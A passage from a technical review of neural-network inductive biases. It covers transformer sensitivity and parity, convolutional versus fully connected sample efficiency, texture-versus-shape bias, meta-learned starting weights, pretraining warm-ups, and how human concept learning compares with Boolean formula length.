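however small the change to the weights. For parity the sensitivity is n, so the bound is close to 1, the same error as answering 0 every time. For majority, sensitivity grows only as the square root of n, so the bound goes to zero. A function of a few fixed bits also escapes, because its sensitivity stays the same as n grows and attention can concentrate on those bits.

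The theorem also bears on code length under random weights, because a sharp solution occupies a small region of weight space. Random draws rarely land there, so the function has a long code. A recurrent network can compute parity with a two-state program, without the averaging.

In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero. When the transformer instead wrote out the parity of each prefix in turn, each step depended on only two bits, and sharpness stayed low even at lengths of about 300.

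The proof covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models attend only to earlier positions. It applies to very long strings and does not directly address the path training takes. Sharpness makes a solution hard to reach and easy to lose, but some runs reached one on short strings.

### Noisy inputs and simpler substitutes

A bias towards low sensitivity should help when the data are noisy, unless the true function is sensitive. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *Trapped by Simplicity*. They computed each label from a clean string, flipped some of the string's bits at random, trained networks on the noisy strings, and tested them on clean ones.

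The typical transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at learning the majority of three or five bits in strings of 20 to 50 bits, even at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did, though both failed in many runs.

For these functions, unlike most, the best guess from a damaged string is the function's own value on that string. Suppose instead that a function returns 1 only when four particular bits are all ones, and that noise flips each bit with probability 0.2. If those four bits are all ones in the noisy string, the chance that they were all ones in the original is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the best guess is 0. Any other values of those bits make 1 even less likely, so the best predictor on noisy data is the constant function "always 0".

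Noise usually simplifies the best predictor in this way. For random functions of many bits, Peters and colleagues calculate that the best predictor's average sensitivity is about 0.34 per input bit when 20% of the bits are flipped, compared with 0.5 for the original function. On 3,200 random functions that depended on a few bits, transformers typically came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings and so learned the wrong function for clean ones.

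That failure alone doesn't show a simplicity bias, because any learner that minimises its error on noisy data would reach the same result. Peters and colleagues therefore used a function whose simpler substitute did almost as well on noisy data. The function returns 1 when exactly three or four of eight bits are ones. Transformers still moved towards the simpler substitute, while LSTMs memorised the training data. Transformers could learn the true function when the training objective included a term rewarding sensitivity, but only if that term had the right strength.

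*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on parities of half the bits in a string. Transformers tolerated wrong labels better but did worse on longer strings. With 8,000 clean examples, both learned the parity of 8 bits out of 16. With 80,000 clean examples and the same number of training steps, the fully connected network learned 11 out of 22, but the transformer failed even at 9 out of 18.

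The transformer failed because it learned too slowly. Its accuracy on its training examples was only about 51%, but with ten times as many steps it learned the function perfectly. Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected network, and only the transformer used dropout and weight decay. Both methods discourage memorising, so some of that transformer's tolerance for noise may come from them and not from attention.

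### Which architecture favours which function

The rankings below hold for the settings in these experiments. The last two rows show which function each architecture learned more easily. The other rows show which rule it learned when both rules fitted the data.

| Function A | Function B | Favoured A | Favoured B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One b for each a | Always 40 b's | LSTM | Transformer, convolutional | Kharitonov and Chaabouni |
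| Middle symbol | Fifth symbol | Transformer, LSTM with strong dropout | Convolutional | Kharitonov and Chaabouni |
| "Thrice" triples new symbols | "Thrice" has no effect on new symbols | Convolutional | Transformer with short embeddings | Kharitonov and Chaabouni |
| Move the main auxiliary | Move the first auxiliary | Transformer after long training | LSTM, transformer stopped early | McCoy and colleagues; Murty and colleagues |
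| Parity of 40 bits | Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | LSTM | Transformer | Bhattamishra and colleagues |
| Long parity, clean labels | Short parity, noisy labels | Fully connected | Transformer | Paren |

No architecture in the table always favours the rule people would call simpler. The convolutional network extended "thrice" to new symbols but failed to find the middle of a string, and the LSTM could count but could not pick out four bits.

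It's hard to say how far such rankings carry over to ordinary data. On reviews labelled as positive or negative, Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs, and the transformers' advantage on sparse functions disappeared when strings varied in length. The experimenters also removed every example that would have separated the rules, whereas a large natural dataset usually contains some. Small tasks can therefore show that two architectures have different preferences, but not how often real data are ambiguous enough for those preferences to matter. Large models also seldom start a new task from random weights, and pretraining can change which rule a network learns.

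## Image-learning experiments: convolution, attention and fully connected layers

A convolutional network's small patches (locality) and shared filters (weight sharing) both have a direct effect on code length.

### One pattern anywhere in an image

Suppose a network has to report whether a particular 3-by-3 pattern of black and white pixels appears anywhere in a 28-by-28 image. The pattern can be in 26 × 26 = 676 places.

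A convolutional network needs one filter, with nine weights and a threshold. A fixed pooling step adds up the filter's outputs over all 676 positions, and an output unit with one weight and one threshold gives the answer. The whole network has 12 parameters.

The obvious fully connected network has a separate hidden unit for each place. Each unit has 784 incoming weights, 775 of them zero, and a threshold. Adding 676 outgoing weights and a final threshold brings the total to 676 × 785 + 677 = 531,337 numbers. A locally connected network, which uses separate weights for each patch, needs 676 × 10 + 677 = 7,437. Locality cuts the count by a factor of about 71, and weight sharing cuts it by a further factor of about 620.

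If a random draw has a one in four chance of getting each number right, these solutions have code lengths of 24 bits, about 15,000 bits and about 1.1 million bits. A short program could write out all 531,337 numbers by looping over the places, so the function has low Kolmogorov complexity, but a random draw must get every copy of the detector right separately.

The advantage reverses for functions that depend on position. A fully connected network needs only one hidden unit to detect whether the pattern is in the top left corner. The convolutional network above can't do this, because pooling discards the position.

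### A proved gap in sample size

A wide enough fully connected network can compute any function that a convolutional one can, so counting weights doesn't prove that fully connected networks need more training examples. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) used the symmetries of training to prove that they do.

One task uses d pixels arranged in a ring. Every image has exactly two white pixels, labelled by whether they are neighbours or have one pixel between them. Suppose pixels 501 and 502 are black in every training image. Swapping them leaves the training set unchanged, but it turns a test image with white pixels at 500 and 501 into one with white pixels at 500 and 502. These two images have opposite labels, but a learner that treats all pixels alike is as likely to answer "neighbours" for one as for the other, so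 it can't tell them apart.

Fully connected networks with independently drawn starting weights are learners of this kind under standard training methods. Li and colleagues proved that they need at least d/10 examples to reduce the expected error to 25%, where d is the number of pixels. For million-pixel images, that is at least 100,000 examples. A two-layer convolutional network that fits nine examples has a 99% chance of classifying every image correctly, whatever the value of d.

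Their main theorem gives a larger gap. The inputs are 2d random numbers from a normal distribution, and the label says whether the squares of the first d add up to more than the squares of the rest. If the starting weights are also drawn from a normal distribution, rotating all the training and test inputs together doesn't change the predictions of a fully connected network trained with SGD. The network therefore has to learn every rotated version of the task equally well. Specifying a rotation takes on the order of d² numbers, so fully connected networks of any depth and width need at least on the order of d² examples. A suitable two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't grow with d. The rotation argument doesn't cover Adam, a popular training method that scales the step for each weight separately, but the d/10 result does.

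Both tasks suit the convolutional design perfectly, so the gap may be smaller on real tasks. Other proofs separate the effects of locality and weight sharing. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) gives a class of problems that convolutional networks learn efficiently because of locality, but that are hard for fully connected networks of reasonable size to learn. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) considers a signal hidden in one of k patches of d pixels each. Ignoring the noise level and logarithmic factors, a fully connected network needs on the order of k²d examples, while a locally connected network without weight sharing needs about k(k + d). If k and d are both 100, that is about a million examples for the fully connected network and 20,000 for the locally connected one.

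### Restoring a photograph without training data

Convolution also affects which images a network can easily produce. In *Deep Image Prior* (2017), Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky restored damaged photographs with a convolutional network that had never trained on any other image. The network receives a fixed block of random numbers as input. Its weights, about two million of them, also start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them until the output resembles the damaged photograph. With enough steps the network also reproduces the damage, but it reproduces the underlying photograph first, so stopping early gives a cleaner picture.

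On nine colour images with added noise, the best version of the untrained network scored 31.00 decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. Two standard methods that also use no training data scored 30.26 and 31.42. When half the pixels were missing, the untrained network beat a specialised method on all 11 test images. Training data still helped with enlarging small images fourfold. On one test set, a network trained on a large collection of images scored 32.10, compared with 29.90 for the untrained network and 28.43 for ordinary interpolation.

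Ulyanov and colleagues also found that the network fitted a photograph much faster than the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. The two images contain the same colours, so the difference must come from how the pixels are arranged. A fully connected output layer with independently drawn weights would fit both equally fast on average, because it has no built-in order for its output pixels.

The network can express static, so this bias is in the path training takes. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) proves that early stopping removes noise even in a simplified network whose spatial filters are fixed in advance, so the effect does not require learned filters. Deeper networks filled large holes better, while adding skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers, made results much worse. The method is still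 in use, and *Net2Net* (2025) combines it with pre-trained networks.

### Texture and shape

In ImageNet photographs, an object's shape and texture usually both indicate the label, so a classifier could rely on either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with 1,280 artificial images. An algorithm gave one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then classified the images into 16 categories. The shape score is the number of answers that matched the shape, divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture.

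People scored 95.9%. Of four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 scored 17.2%, ResNet-50 22.1%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

Local texture is enough to classify many ImageNet images. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses 70% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network reached only 10% on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape score of 81%, so the architecture can learn to classify by shape when the data require it.

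Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They used large letters made of copies of a small letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large one.

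### Architecture, data and augmentation

Hermann and colleagues then varied the architecture and the training separately. Replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 changed the shape score only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. The attention covered only a small window around each position, so the test changed how the network combines neighbouring pixels but kept the operation local. Across four convolutional designs with the same kind of cropping, scores ranged from 11.2% to 28.2%.

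Data augmentation had a larger effect. Standard training shows the network random crops, some as small as 8% of the photograph, which often cut off the object's outline. Using centre crops raised ResNet-50's score from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger random crops with colour changes, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

A network with a low shape score can still encode shape. A simple classifier using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify the shape of the repainted images 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. The network's final layers made less use of the shape information than they could have.

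The test with repainted images also has flaws. Texture fills the background as well as the object, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background raises shape scores without any change to the networks. People in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add that the score is only a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A ResNet-50 had a texture score of 0.77 on the repainted images, but on their own set of 6,000 images it scored 0.49, which is almost no preference.

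In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead removed one kind of information at a time. In some tests they cut photographs into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the shapes of parts but keeps the texture. In others they smoothed away the texture and kept the main edges. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each network kept.

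| Observer | Type | Pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | Convolutional | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | Convolutional | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 24% | 89% |
| ViT | Transformer | 64% | 92% |
| Swin | Transformer | 71% | 91% |
| CLIP ViT | Transformer trained with captions | 76% | 95% |

Shuffling hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Better training brought the same architecture within two points of ViT. EfficientNet remained at 24% even though it has more weights than ResNet-50, so its design may matter. But most of these networks were pretrained in different ways, so the comparison can't show whether it does.

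The subject of the training images also affects which features a network relies on. A ResNet-50 trained on satellite images, where fields and housing have distinctive surfaces, depended much more on texture than one trained on everyday objects. For medical images, colour was often the most important feature.

### Vision transformers and larger models

Kim and colleagues found that, among transformers trained with the same strategy, Swin and CMT were more sensitive to shape than ViT. Swin restricts attention to shifting windows and CMT adds convolutions, while ViT's attention covers the whole image from the first layer. Locality seems to have helped with shape here, so it doesn't necessarily push a network towards texture.

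Models that combine images with language also favour shape more than the early convolutional networks did. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found shape scores mostly between 53% and 74% when such models answered questions about the repainted images. CLIP's image encoder, which many of them use, scored about 60% alone. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved one model's score between 49% and 72%, so the answer depends on more than the image network. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old.

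The training objective also influences how much a model relies on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, rely much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do. Gavrikov and colleagues describe classifiers built from image generators as the only known models to reach human shape scores.

### Measuring the bias by frequency

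*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* measures simplicity bias in trained CLIP models by dividing their sensitivity to low image frequencies by their sensitivity to high ones. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail. To measure sensitivity to a frequency band, the method blends only that band of an image towards the same band of another image and records how much the model's output changes.

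An earlier method blended whole images and measured complexity by the total change in output, so a complex model with small outputs could look simpler than a simple model with large outputs. Dividing one sensitivity by the other removes this problem.

After further training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 3.18 for ViT, 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101. The two ResNets differ by a larger factor than ViT and ResNet-50 do, so the difference between attention and convolution doesn't fully explain the results. Before this training, ResNet-101 had a stronger bias than ResNet-50, so their order also depends on the data.

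The study then adjusted the bias by smoothing the ReLU units in the ResNets and rescaling layer normalisation in ViT. The best level depended on the task:

- **New versions of the CIFAR-10 test:** a stronger bias helped. ResNet-50's average accuracy over the original test and two newer ones rose from 90.7% to 92.1%, then fell slightly with more smoothing.
- **Wildlife photographs from new camera locations:** the ResNets did best with slightly more bias, and ViT with slightly less. These images contain more fine detail.
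- **Blur, fog and other damage:** a moderate increase helped the ResNets, while ViT did best unchanged.
- **Adversarial attacks**, which use the network's gradients to find tiny changes that fool it: a stronger bias usually hurt. Under one attack, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41% to 27%. Weakening ViT's bias raised its accuracy from 22% to 33%.

Most gains on ordinary tasks were only a point or two. These models were also pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images, which may reduce the effect of the architecture's bias.

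### What more data changes

More examples can close the gap between fully connected and convolutional networks. The two-pixel task has only 2d possible images, so a fully connected network could train on all of them. For the sums of squares, the number of examples needed can be impractically large. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, that number is d², or about 5.7 billion, up to a constant factor.

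The advantage of convolution over attention can reverse. When Goldblum and colleagues compared GoogLeNet with ViT, GoogLeNet did better on CIFAR-10, but ViT did better on the much larger ImageNet.

More photographs of the same kind don't determine whether a network uses texture or shape, because both rules still fit them. ResNet-50 had a shape score of 22% after training on more than a million such photographs. Scores rose when new data or augmentation made texture less reliable. Larger scale may also help. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report that their model came closer than any earlier one to people's balance of shape and texture, but the amount of data was not the only difference between it and smaller models.

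Some differences remained among networks trained on the same large dataset. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled the image pieces, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 lost more than three quarters of their accuracy, while Swin lost less than a third.

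## Experiments that change the starting weights or redesign the architecture

Most of the comparisons so far started each network from random weights, so they measured the combined effect of the architecture and random initialization. Starting from chosen weights leaves the parameter-function map unchanged but may place the network closer to functions that were hard to reach from a random start. If the right starting weights can make a transformer learn like a convolutional network, much of what looked like the architecture's bias comes from the starting weights.

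### Starting weights from practice

Meta-learning finds starting weights by training on many related tasks. One common method trains a copy of the network on a few examples of one task and measures the copy's error on other examples of that task. It then discards the copy and adjusts the original weights so that a copy trained the same way would make a smaller error. After thousands of tasks, a network that starts from the adjusted weights needs only a little training to learn a similar task.

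McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, applied this method to an LSTM and a family of invented languages, each with its own rules for dividing sounds into syllables. One language left "kep" alone, another added a vowel to avoid ending a syllable in a consonant, and a third dropped the "p". After 100 examples of a new language, the LSTM with meta-learned weights got 98.8% of test words right, compared with 6.5% for the same LSTM with random weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, put the number of examples needed from random weights at roughly 20,000. Meta-learning the starting weights took far more data, with 200 examples from each of 20,000 languages.

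Meta-learning also widened the gap between the languages that were easy for the LSTM to learn and those that were hard. From random weights, languages that changed the ranking of their rules from one word shape to another took 3.6 times as many examples to learn as languages that kept the ranking consistent. From meta-learned weights, they took 97 times as many. But the new bias didn't extend far beyond the practice data. The practice words had at most five sounds, and accuracy on words of six sounds was only 59%.

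### One bias in four architectures

These results concern one architecture. In February 2025, Bencomo and colleagues asked whether meta-training could give very different architectures the same bias. They meta-trained 430 small fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. Their method also learned how far and in which direction to move each weight, so the results can't be attributed to the starting weights alone. The meta-learned networks took a single training step on each new task, while networks with random starting weights took up to 200.

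In the first task, the networks learned rules about 16 objects that differed in colour, shape, size and pattern. They received each object either as a picture or as four bits. With ten examples of a rule, networks that started from random weights reached accuracies between 77.5% and 85.9%, depending on the architecture and the input format. Meta-learned networks all reached between 93.5% and 94.7%. Scores near 100% have less room to differ, but the relative difference in error rates shrank too. The worst network made 1.6 times as many errors as the best before meta-learning and 1.2 times as many after it.

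The second task was to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each.

| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | Meta-learned on 30 alphabets | Meta-learned on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Meta-learning cut the gap between the convolutional network and the transformer from 62 points to 5. The LSTM improved but stayed about as far behind the convolutional network as before. When the practice alphabets were all ancient, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network only 5. The number of alphabets doesn't explain this drop, because five European alphabets worked about as well as all 30. Locality and weight sharing seem to have given the convolutional network something the transformer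 had to learn from suitable practice.

The third task was to work out an unknown modulus m from noisy examples of x mod m, where x ranged from 0 to 99. Networks meta-trained on odd values of m did fairly well on even ones. With 20 examples, their mean squared errors were between 0.9 and 2.5, compared with 5 to 35 for networks trained for ten steps from random weights. Meta-learning also changed the ranking of the architectures. Among the networks that received numbers as images, the transformer had the lowest error from random weights but the highest after meta-learning.

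Meta-learning on values of m from 1 to 20 didn't help any architecture learn functions with values from 21 to 40. The LSTM that read numbers as bits did worst, with a mean squared error of 113 even when given an example for each of the 100 values of x. Always answering with the function's average value would give an error of about 80, and the same LSTM reached 22 after ten training steps from random weights. On the values used in meta-learning, it had the lowest error of any network, 0.018. Bencomo and colleagues plotted the outputs of another meta-learned LSTM, which received images, and found that the curves still resembled those for the moduli used in meta-learning. More than one training step might have helped.

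The probabilities that a prior assigns to all functions add up to 1, so practice can shorten the codes of some functions only by lengthening the codes of others. The functions whose codes get longer are often ones that nobody wants to learn, but here they included the test tasks.

### A preference for simplicity or a counter

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether training a network mostly on simple tasks gives it a preference for simplicity. They used 5,000 artificial languages and measured each one's complexity by the length of its grammar in bits. LSTMs first trained mostly on simple languages learned new languages as well as those first trained mostly on complex ones, and both groups did much better than LSTMs without this earlier training.

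Practice on a single language could help as much as practice on all 5,000. One such language consists of the strings abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, which require the network to count. Languages simple enough for a finite-state machine to recognize gave little or no benefit. Goodale and colleagues conclude that practice builds reusable mechanisms such as counters, rather than a general preference for short descriptions.

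They supported this explanation by repeating the experiment with GRUs, whose state can't hold an unlimited count. The GRUs gained nothing from the same practice. The evidence is indirect because nobody looked inside the LSTMs for the counters, but it suggests that practice can make counting simpler for an LSTM only because the architecture is able to count, which would limit how far data can change the functions an architecture finds simple.

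### Redesigning the transformer for one task

The reverse experiment keeps the random starting weights and changes the design. In July 2026, Teney and colleagues took small transformers and replaced two fixed functions with adjustable curves: GELU and the softmax that turns query-key matches into attention weights. They tuned the curves using examples left out of training, as in the group's 2025 search for activation functions. They then froze the curves and trained new transformers from scratch.

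The experiments covered eight algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, copying a sequence and checking brackets. On addition and nested modular arithmetic, the redesigned transformers learned two to three times as fast as well-tuned standard ones. On some tasks, the results also varied much less between random starts. Most of the benefit came from replacing the GELU activation function.

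Few of these gains carried over to other tasks. A design tuned for addition also helped with addition of reversed numbers, but many designs did worse than a standard transformer on other tasks. The comparison stopped after a fixed number of steps, so some designs may only have learned more slowly. A curve tuned to one task resembles the polynomial language with x³ − 4x² built in, which gives one family of functions shorter codes and other functions longer ones.

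The gains on English text and computer code were much smaller. On a set of children's stories, the redesign usually raised next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point, and by 2.4 points at most. These small gains carried over to other text datasets, but this is only weak evidence of a shared bias, because the designs performed so similarly on text that a transferred design was unlikely to do much worse. A search that started from the softmax barely changed it, so the softmax may already be close to the best choice nearby. Starting from GELU, the search found something slightly better.

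### Pretraining as new vocabulary

Large language models usually start a new task from pretrained weights, which is why *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) calls pretraining a "soft" inductive bias for later training. Pretraining adds vocabulary to a network's description language. Once the network can perform a computation, later training only has to refer to it, so every function that uses the computation has a shorter code. Pretraining therefore moves what Ebtekar and colleagues call the information vantage point, and a pretrained model's language depends on its data as well as its design.

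Pretraining can also make architectures perform more alike, even without outside data. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, compared a transformer with S4, a recurrent design built to carry information over long distances. On a benchmark of six tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 items, the transformer averaged 74.3% when trained from random weights and S4 averaged 86.1%. When the researchers first pretrained both networks to fill in hidden items in the tasks' own training sequences, the averages rose to 86.2% and 86.8%.

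Pretraining takes extra computation, but the gains remained when Amos and colleagues gave both methods the same amount. So the transformer could learn from the data most of what S4 has built in. But it was less efficient than S4, and a harder version of the task with 65,536 items required too much computation to run on the transformer.

Adapting a pretrained model can take very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5, a 7.6-billion-weight language model that solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems. They raised this to 91% by training 13 numbers, which a fixed recipe turned into changes across the whole network. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, about the length of an interpreter between two tiny universal languages. Those 208 bits specify the improved model, given the original model and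 the recipe.

This worked only with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When the researchers trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions, the score rose only to 83%. Larger models needed smaller updates. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, in which case the short update mostly selected a skill it already had. The update would still be a short code for the skill in Qwen's language, but most of the information behind the skill would have come from pretraining.

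A much smaller model gave a similar result. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a pretrained language model learned to classify sentences when the number of trained values was only about 0.5% of the number of weights being adapted. Small image networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. The tasks and models differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

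### Larger models

The two studies of starting weights and redesign used tiny networks. Bencomo and colleagues used at most eight layers, and Teney and colleagues at most four. Neither study shows whether frontier models with different architectures would still favor different functions after pretraining on the same text. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data.

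Two papers from autumn 2026 test the effect of changing the starting weights at a larger scale, though only in transformers. Both study a short warm-up on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. One common warm-up uses strings of interleaved brackets in which every opening bracket has a later closing match.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested models with 500 million to 7 billion weights. After a bracket warm-up of about a billion tokens, average scores on ten benchmarks rose by 1.3 points for models with 3 billion weights and by 0.6 points for models with 7 billion. A warm-up of the same length on ordinary text made almost no difference.

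Earlier researchers had suggested that training on brackets teaches a model to expect nested grammar. But grammar scores didn't improve consistently, while the models got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. The warm-up seems to have added an operation for finding an earlier item, much as practice gave Goodale's LSTMs a counter. A warm-up on a different operation, removing duplicates from a list, left the average score 7.2 points lower even after 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

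In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that models given a synthetic warm-up never predicted text better than models given only ordinary pretraining with the same total computation. Their largest test used a model with 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens. Adding the warm-up on top of the normal training helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but with the best random starting weights, the benefit was gone at a billion tokens.

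They also repeated an earlier group's warm-up experiment. With that group's random starting weights, the warm-up reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. When they drew the initial numbers that represent each token from a narrower range, the model with no warm-up improved by 9.0%, and the warm-up then made no difference. Part of the warm-up's apparent benefit had come from comparing it with poorly chosen random weights.

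Yamaguchi's gains are in benchmark scores, while Stern's main comparisons are of prediction error. Extra training is unlikely to explain Yamaguchi's result, because a model with 3 billion weights scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text with the warm-up, while the same model without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary how the random starting weights were drawn, so better random weights might have closed some of that gap.

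Stern and colleagues also tracked how well the models predicted the warm-up data. This ability began to decline as soon as ordinary pretraining started. It declined even after a warm-up on computer code, which shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary text. When the same material instead made up 5% of every batch, the models kept the ability, but their predictions of ordinary text did not significantly improve.

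## Human concept learning compared with networks

Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have measured which functions people find simple. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to learn rules that divide eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three two-valued features, such as size (small or large), color (black or white) and shape (square or triangular). Each rule is a Boolean function of three bits, so researchers can give the same rules to a network.

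### Six types of rule

There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many are the same rule with the features swapped or a feature's two values reversed, which leaves six distinct types. In the table, the bits a, b and c stand for the features.

| Type | Rule for the first group | Members | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1 |
| II | a and b are equal | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 2 |
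| III | a is 0 if c is 0, b is 0 if c is 1 | 000, 001, 010, 101 | 1.5 |
| IV | At most one bit is 1 | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 1.5 |
| V | a is 0, but 011 and 111 swap groups | 000, 001, 010, 111 | 2 |
| VI | The number of ones is even | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 3 |

People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Memorising each object's group would take the same effort for every type. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* explains that psychologists therefore often take the differences in difficulty as a sign that people look for rules.

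*Comparing methods of category learning* pictures the types on a cube, which makes the sensitivities easy to check. Each object is a corner, and each of the 12 edges joins two objects that differ in one feature. Sensitivity is the number of edges that join objects from different groups, divided by 4. Type I has four such edges, types III and IV have six each, types II and V have eight each, and type VI has all 12.

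Type IV is three-bit majority with the answers reversed, and type II is the parity of two bits, with the third bit irrelevant. A learner biased towards low sensitivity should therefore find type IV easier than type II, but the people in the 1961 study found type IV harder. The low-entropy bias in random networks does not affect this comparison, because all six types divide the objects into two equal groups.

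### Difficulty as formula length

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the difficulty of a concept depends on the length of its shortest formula in AND, OR and NOT. The length is the number of times features appear in the formula, counting repeats. Type II, for example, is "(a and b) or (not a and not b)", which has length 4.

Feldman tested 41 types of concept with three or four features on 215 people. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants saw all the examples and non-examples of a "species" together for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every object from memory.

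Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer, and was higher when the smaller of the two groups was labelled as examples. Together, these factors explained about half the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.50), and most of the unexplained variation was in concepts with four features. For the six original types, Feldman's formula lengths were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which exactly matches their order of difficulty for people. Feldman concluded that the difficulty people have with a concept reflects its intrinsic mathematical complexity, not a bias peculiar to humans.

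The exact match between formula length and human difficulty fails when shorter formulas are used. Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used rules of thumb, which missed shorter formulas for two of the types. Type III can be written as "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)", with a length of 4. Type IV can be written as "(not a and (not b or not c)) or (not b and not c)", with a length of 5. Types II and III then have the same length, although people found type III harder.

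Adding an operator changes the lengths much more. Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Type | Length found by Feldman | Shortest with AND, OR, NOT | Shortest with XOR as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 |

If XOR is allowed as an operator, type VI has a shorter formula than types III and IV, but people find it the hardest type. The difference between formula lengths with and without XOR has no constant bound as the number of features grows, because a formula must write out an operation every time it is used, while a program can define it once and reuse it. For example, the parity of n bits has a formula of length n with XOR, and of length n² without it when n is a power of two. The complexity Feldman measured is therefore intrinsic to a concept only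 once the operators are fixed.

### Which operators people seem to use

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) modelled rule learning as Bayesian inference. In their model, a grammar generates formulas at random, one symbol at a time, and each formula's prior is the probability of generating it. The model then weights each formula by how well it fits the labelled examples, allowing for some exceptions. This is similar to Solomonoff induction, but with a small grammar in place of a universal computer.

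For example, "red or square" has three symbols (two features and one operator). Without an XOR operator, "red or square but not both" takes at least eight, as in "(red or square) and not (red and square)". If each symbol had a probability of 1/4, the code lengths would be 6 bits and 16 bits, and the first formula would be 1,024 times as probable before the learner saw any examples. If the grammar also had an XOR operator with a probability of 1/4, both rules would take 6 bits.

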